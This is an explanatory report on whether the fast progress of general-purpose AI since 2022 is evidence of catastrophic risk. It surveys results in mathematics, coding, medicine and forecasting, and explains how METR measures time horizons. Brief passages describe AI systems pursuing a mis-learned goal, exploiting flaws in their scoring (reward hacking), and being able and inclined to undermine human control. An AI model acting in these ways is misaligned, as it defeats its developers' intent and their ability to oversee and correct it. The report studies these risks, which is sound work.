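# The pace of general-purpose AI progress since 2022 and whether it is evidence of catastrophic risk

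## What the question asks

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming, mathematics and research, whereas most earlier AI programs did one thing. They came to wide public attention in late 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and they have improved quickly since. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that three years after ChatGPT's launch, leading systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple instructions, and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists, none of which they could do reliably at the launch. It adds that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for analysing public talk about AI, cites later achievements, including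 new solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics and the discovery of serious flaws in widely used software that human security experts could not find.

Some observers take this speed as a reason to expect a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Others agree that progress has been fast but don't think it is much evidence of danger. Part of the disagreement is real, and part comes from conflating separate claims or defining catastrophe differently.

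### How developers make and improve a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Developers train the network on examples rather than programming its abilities by hand. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called "weights", to reduce the error.

Pretraining is the first stage and takes the most computation. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network is given a stretch of text with the last word missing and has to supply it. Developers repeat this kind of exercise over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network has broad information and can use context, but it does not yet behave like a useful assistant or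 have the skills of one.

Further training adds those. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. People can do the scoring, but where a task has a checkable answer, a program can do it instead, for example by testing code or checking a sum. Bengio and colleagues call this second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No person has to read each attempt, so developers can run very many, which helps explain why progress has been so quick in mathematics and programming. Experts disagree about how far the gains carry over to work such as legal reasoning, where correctness is harder to establish.

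A trained model can also do better without further training if it uses more computation when answering. "Reasoning systems" use that computation to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about a dark thing that lives high up until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model that didn't write out these steps answered "a sugar cube" and then explained at length why this fitted. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and answered that it was the coffee bean.

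The last component is ordinary software. By itself, a language model only turns one piece of text into another. Developers wrap it in code, called scaffolding, that gives it a memory, a web browser and the means to run programs. The scaffolding also feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can select the next one. The combination is called an agent. A user states a goal, and the agent works towards it over many steps with little supervision. This makes mistakes more serious than they are in a chatbot, because someone reading a chatbot's answer may still catch the mistake, whereas an agent may have acted on it before anyone looks.

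Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Researchers also estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a stated probability. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

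Measures like these track what a model can do, not what it tends to do with its abilities. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and a capable system can still lack it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal in training.

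### What would count as a catastrophe

Most people in this dispute use "catastrophic risk" to mean the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law for developers of frontier models, sets a far lower bar of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reserves the word "existential" for extinction or an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. One could reasonably expect an incident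 of the Californian size within a few years and still think extinction very unlikely, so a claim that the pace of progress "shows catastrophic risk" needs to specify which definition it uses.

Catastrophes would also come about in different ways, and a fast pace does not bear on all of them equally.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Capability matters directly here because a more knowledgeable model is more useful to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An attacker still needs materials and equipment, but it is hard to say how much of an obstacle those remain.

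Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. Fast progress is evidence mainly about ability. It is at best indirect evidence about tendency, although the two may not be wholly independent, since early findings suggest that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. People decide whether to give systems the opportunity, and they may do so more freely when they are in a hurry.

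Wider social breakdown can happen without malicious people or a rogue AI. In this scenario, jobs disappear, a few people gain power over the rest, systems that nobody properly oversees make important decisions, and institutions do not adapt in time. Speed is part of the harm, but what matters is how fast AI is adopted, which can lag far behind the technology. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars. Public distrust, regulation and infrastructure have made their large-scale rollout much slower than early predictions, even where the cars have better safety records than human drivers.

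*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the risk differently, into two routes to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts cases by whether a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody intended the killing. The unintended cases are easy to forget, and they are arguably where haste would do the most damage.

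### Three claims that people run together

The question involves three claims: that AI progress has been fast, that very capable AI will come soon, and that very capable AI will be disastrous. Each could be true while the others are false, but people often move from one to the next as if they were a single claim.

Tests can settle much of the question of whether AI progress has been fast, because it concerns the past. The claim that very capable AI will come soon is what the field calls a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. A common milestone is artificial general intelligence, which 80,000 Hours defines as AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks, or at least on the most economically valuable ones. Fast progress so far supports a short timeline but doesn't establish it, because the timeline also depends on how far away the milestone is and whether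 the speed will last. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will level off before 2030 for lack of data or energy, and also plausible that it will accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research.

The claim that very capable AI will be disastrous is of a different sort. It is about what would happen if such systems existed, and doesn't say when they will. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) present the case for existential risk as an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Fast progress supports the first premise but is little evidence for or against the second.

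Many people in the American public debate accept one of these claims without the other. Morris sorts opinions by valence (how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is), effectiveness (how capable) and trajectory (how fast it develops and spreads). People who hold the positions she labels Hype and Doom agree that AI is powerful and moving fast, but disagree about whether it is good or bad. Some people appear in both groups. Morris cites an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as an example of Hype, and also lists him among the signatories of a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. People who hold the position she labels Denial strongly disapprove of AI and believe that it works badly and improves slowly.

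People can also worry about AI for reasons other than its recent pace. 80,000 Hours has argued since 2016, six years before ChatGPT, that AI could pose catastrophic risks. It also holds that a system without general intelligence, such as one that excelled only at biotechnology, could do grave harm.

### When an observation is evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to calculate how much the observation should change the probability of the claim. Even a striking observation is not evidence if it is equally likely either way.

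A person who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely might try a newly released model, find it far better than the last one, and become much more worried. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, described this pattern after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He argues that the change of mind can make sense if she had not expected such a good model so soon, or if she had meanwhile learned something else, such as that worried experts were quitting their jobs. But if she had fully expected a model like this one, her earlier estimate should already have allowed for it, and the release by itself gives her no new reason for alarm. Carlsmith decided that his own earlier published estimate had been too low, and he does not infer that she should calm down. He suspects that advances people foresee on paper often don't feel real until they arrive.

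If the new model did surprise her, it is natural for her to become afraid. She can take less comfort than before in the thought that dangerous systems are far off or might never come. Anyone who thinks such systems have a fair chance of causing disaster should then think disaster more likely overall. She may also worry about time, because faster growth in capabilities worsens what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": capabilities grow quickly, evidence about their risks comes in slowly, and governments must either act too early on poor information or wait and leave people exposed.

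Yet the same surprise should also make a hopeful person more hopeful. Hype and Doom both predict rapid progress, so rapid progress is evidence against forecasts of slow progress but does little to decide between those two. As slow futures come to look less likely, very good and disastrous futures both look more likely, and the ratio between them stays the same for her. To change that ratio, she would need other evidence, such as whether alignment methods still work on stronger models or whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. Bengio and colleagues treat the balance between attack and defence as unsettled, since an agent that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them.

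Fast progress might itself raise the risk of catastrophe if it cuts testing short or pushes rival developers to take chances. Someone who believes this has good reason to treat fast progress as a bad sign. But the belief is about how companies and governments behave under time pressure, so it needs evidence of that behavior, which benchmark scores don't provide.

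## What general models could do, 2022 to 2026

The change since 2022 is clearest in mathematics, because its problems come in familiar levels of difficulty, from school exercises to conjectures that went unresolved for more than a century, and the correctness of a proof is objective.

### Mathematics

In June 2022 Google presented Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It solved about half the problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions, while earlier language models had solved fewer than one in ten. The researchers checked only Minerva's final answers against an answer key, so it got credit even when it reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

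By 2025, language models could write proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, sets six problems that each require a full written argument. Scientific American reported that an experimental OpenAI system attempted the July 2025 problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the students did, without the internet or mathematical software. Three former medallists graded its proofs and gave it 35 of 42 points for five correct solutions, exactly the minimum for a gold medal. Of the 630 contestants, 26 scored higher. A Google DeepMind system got the same score from the Olympiad's own graders. The problems were new, but they were designed for gifted teenagers to solve in a few hours.

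Research problems carry no such guarantee. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right in the second round of First Proof, a test that leading mathematicians built from research-level questions. Scientific American reported the result under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. By then OpenAI was also trying unreleased models on unsolved problems. In May one of them disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its unreleased model Astra found the arguments, and people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quoted the company's estimate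 that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in computation at its public prices. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem concerns the behaviour of fluids and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. Its model had attempted about 4,000, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, a product the company sells to the public. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.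 Usually, people only picked the problem and worded the request.

One of the 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems involve finding the best way to satisfy many constraints at once, and when that takes too long, computer scientists settle for a good approximation. According to the rough version of the conjecture in Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find for one such problem. This has consequences for many other problems. One is Max Cut, where the task is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody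 knows how to solve quickly.

OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small core program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, however unusual the argument, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended mathematical claim.

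The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that her husband published in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, she called the construction completely new, "some alien craziness", and said the paper was so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. A day after the release, people understood hardly any of the 372 proofs. This made checking in Lean more important, but Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

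The same release included a faster way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers on which much of scientific computing and AI depends. The school method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Fifty years of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected that 2 was the true value. OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25, by an approach that Aaronson calls completely different from the earlier ones. Three weeks later, a human expert wrote up the method with an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do better than 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports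 that the proof came with a partial check in Lean. The result refutes the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero all lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, with real parts between 0 and 1. Under the hypothesis, all the points in the strip lie on its centre line, at 1/2. This would give the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its predicted value.

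AI systems went from partial results on the Riemann hypothesis to a full proof in about three months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the critical strip have a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a thin region at the strip's edges that narrows with height. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

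Alpöge played a large part in the work, well beyond writing a prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. The argument is based on a method that settled a similar question about curves, using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Repeated zeros of this kind have no obvious meaning for whole numbers, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them through a long chain of constructions known as theta lifts. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he decided not to publish.

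He published 17 million lines of Lean instead, and dozens of volunteers spent the next day checking them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the volunteers compiled the code and all got the same raw proof. They used two separate tools to confirm that its final theorem was exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted earlier. They then ran the raw proof through Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, and it passed every check. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false argument. A version of only 76,000 lines existed by 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that it also passed outside checks.

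When Maier wrote, three days after the release, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including its author. Humans may also have proved the result in a different way. Williams reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

### Software

In 2022 an AI programming tool typically completed a line or short function that a programmer had started. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the change since then using estimates from METR, a Berkeley research group, of how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. The model behind the first ChatGPT could handle tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about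 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. One of METR's longer test tasks, which takes a person about eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by rewriting its core for graphics chips while keeping all of its functions. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported that public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

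Code can pass its tests and still be clumsy, ignore a project's conventions or make later changes harder. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. So the strongest coding models can finish several days' work, but a maintainer would still reject much of what they submit.

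Some software has to meet a stricter standard than passing tests, which try a program on a limited number of inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property on every input within stated limits. Few projects used to attempt it because it took so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not show that the library is secure in every respect.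 As with the Riemann hypothesis, a program checks the proofs, which made work on 123 libraries feasible.

### Medicine, music and forecasting

In 2022, researchers mostly tested language models' medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. That December, a Google team reported that a model had correctly answered about two-thirds of a set written in the style of the American licensing exam. These questions include all the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. A doctor seeing a new patient starts without either and must decide what to ask and which tests to order.

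In Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, its AI system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The emergency cases are more relevant to everyday medicine, because a generalist would normally refer the rarest cases to a specialist. All the patients were simulated, so the study did not test how well the system would cope with a frightened or confused person who leaves out the important symptom.

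Musical ability is harder to score, but the spread of AI music can be measured. In January 2023 Google researchers presented MusicLM, which turned a written description into a few minutes of music, and said they had no plans to release it. By October 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all its uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, though Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, and it found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. The figures show that anyone can now produce passable music in bulk, but not that AI composes as well as good musicians do.

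Forecasting is a better test, because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament in early 2026 in which 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions about events in the following months. Ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a margin small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus had found the professionals ahead by about 20 points. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the best AI systems had probably caught up with skilled humans on its own, separate benchmark.

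The firm Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the institute's questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be forecast by checking a sports database and are unlike the unprecedented situations that worry decision-makers. It adds that the top systems may only be recombining prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It applies less to a tournament in which bots and professionals forecast the same questions, and the gap has nearly closed there too.

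### The AI effect

Much of this would have seemed implausible in 2022. In June of that year the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in The Economist how he and a colleague had put nonsense questions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. Around the same time Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the field, listed five things he expected AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to translate any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Another was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's instructions. AI has since made a lot of progress on the first, but the FrontierCode result suggests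 that it still can't do the second reliably.

Such doubts lasted well beyond 2022. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its 372 results fifteen months later.

People often find achievements like these less impressive in hindsight than they had expected. The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine can do it. Hofstadter gave the idea its best-known form in 1979, when he quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In August 2026, thezvi gave a recent example, observing that few of the people who used to gloat over how bad language models were at mathematics still mention it.

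The habit can be unfair, but it is sometimes a reasonable response to new information. Hofstadter also guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to think less of chess as a test of intelligence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes a similar change of mind about forecasting. In 2025 he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, when he was working with an AI forecasting company, he thought the models were close. He had also come to believe that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than he once thought, because a machine can replace much of it with exhaustive research into how often similar things have happened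 before.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis now raises the same difficulty. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who called it the result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability behind the proof doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and programming, and a model with that ability could still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof's correctness doesn't settle how much else a system that can find it is able to do.

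### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In 2026, chatbots still got some questions wrong that a local official could easily answer. Before the American midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that 14% of their answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. A month later, Alpöge released the proof he had found with another version of Claude. Anthropic said of the voting test that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results through the ordinary website.

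The contrast probably arises because voting rules vary by place and change between elections, so a model has to find the current page and detect when its own information is out of date. Skill at long arguments helps little with that. De Neufville found related weaknesses in forecasting agents, which cannot always read web pages that humans read easily and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. He expects better access to documents to fix the first problem fairly soon, but thinks the second will take longer.

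## How the speed of progress is measured

The achievements of the past four years show that models have become much more capable, but they don't give a rate. Nobody can say, for example, how many times harder the Riemann hypothesis is than an Olympiad problem. To measure speed, researchers need a single scale that covers models from both 2022 and 2026. METR's time horizons use human working time as the unit, while Epoch AI, another research group, has built a capability index.

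### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, every task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

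METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

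METR tests a model by wrapping it in scaffolding and running it six times on every task, with limits on time and how much text it can generate. A scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff then look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring (known as reward hacking) and correct the marks.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve. The curve works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so that a success rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes, the formula is:

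ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task gets twice as long, so METR is assuming that every doubling lowers the log-odds by the same amount, β. The number α sets the height of the curve and is larger for more capable models. METR finds the α and β that best match each model's successes and failures.

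At the 50% horizon, the left side of the formula is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

In this imaginary example, a model makes 20 runs at each of five task lengths. Its results fall exactly on a logistic curve, unlike real results.

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Successes in 20 runs | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
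| 4 minutes | 2 | 18 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 15 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 64 minutes | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 8 | 5 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 10 | 2 | 1/9 | −2.20 |

From one row to the next, the task gets four times as long, which is two doublings, and the log-odds fall by 1.10, so β is 1.10/2, or 0.55. The log-odds reach zero where log₂(t) is 6, so α is 0.55 × 6, or 3.30, and the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For the 80% horizon, log₂(t) is (3.30 − 1.39)/0.55, or about 3.47, which gives about 11 minutes. A user who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can therefore give it tasks only about a sixth as long as the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could shift the result.

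The last step is to estimate the trend. Suppose a second imaginary model comes out eight months later with a 50% horizon of 256 minutes. The horizon has doubled twice in eight months, so the doubling time is four months. With many models, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date and fits a straight line through the models that were the best of their time. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the growth to look exponential.

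A horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

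### From seven months to under four

METR published the method in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones, and for models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

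With either set of tasks, a later starting year gives a shorter doubling time, as one would expect if progress had sped up. The new tasks also made the recent trend steeper, because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two sets share 155 tasks, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions against treating them as independent replications.

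By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also gave models tasks whose results people have to judge, and these tasks raise separate problems.

A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every d months reaches 2^(20/d) hours over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026.

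| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 4.8 | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

The original trend would have led to about seven hours. The best public models reached 27 hours, nearly four times as long, but well short of the 47 hours that a steady 3.6-month doubling would have produced. Growth from one hour to 27 implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months. The 3.6-month and 4.2-month figures can both be sound, because a trend line through many models doesn't have to pass through the first and the last, growth may have been slower early in the period, and the new tasks may give somewhat different horizons from the old ones.

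The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. A rise to 27 hours means doubling every 3.5 months from the low end and every 5.1 months from the high end, both faster than the old trend of seven months. For the old trend to have held from a one-hour start, the 27-hour figure would have to be too high by a factor of almost four.

The doubling times of seven months, four months and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they shouldn't be read as evidence of steady acceleration. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR had found in January for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, put the newer pace at about tenfold growth a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every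 3.6 months also comes to about tenfold growth a year. So by November growth had not slowed, and there was little sign that it had sped up further.

These estimates cover only public models, and outsiders know much less about unreleased ones. METR got inside access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

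### How much the horizons depend on tasks, timing and curves

To find the point at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best models could do almost all of the tasks, even in the enlarged set.

When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data, and a few chance results can then change the estimate a lot. Suppose a model succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on 256-minute tasks and 15 of 20 on 1,024-minute tasks. A straight line through the two log-odds, plotted against the logarithm of task length, reaches a 50% success rate at about 68 hours. One more success on the longer tasks would raise that estimate to about 180 hours. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which reduces these swings but doesn't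 eliminate them.

The real intervals are therefore wide. In METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 minutes to 21 hours. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* wrote that "there simply isn't enough data for reliable conclusions." The January revision narrowed the interval to between about three and 12 hours. But the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released a few weeks later, was very wide again, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote that she didn't take its 12-hour estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks and has more often guessed how long those take humans. In May METR put a warning on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It tried to raise that ceiling with the harder tasks behind November's 27-hour figure.

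More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Running the models more often on the existing tasks is much cheaper but adds little information, because repeated runs on the same task mostly give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates predicted by the kind of curve METR uses, the figure would have been about 60%.

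With so little data at the top, statistical details also start to affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less.

#### The human times

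The human completion times are another weak point, especially for the longest tasks. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

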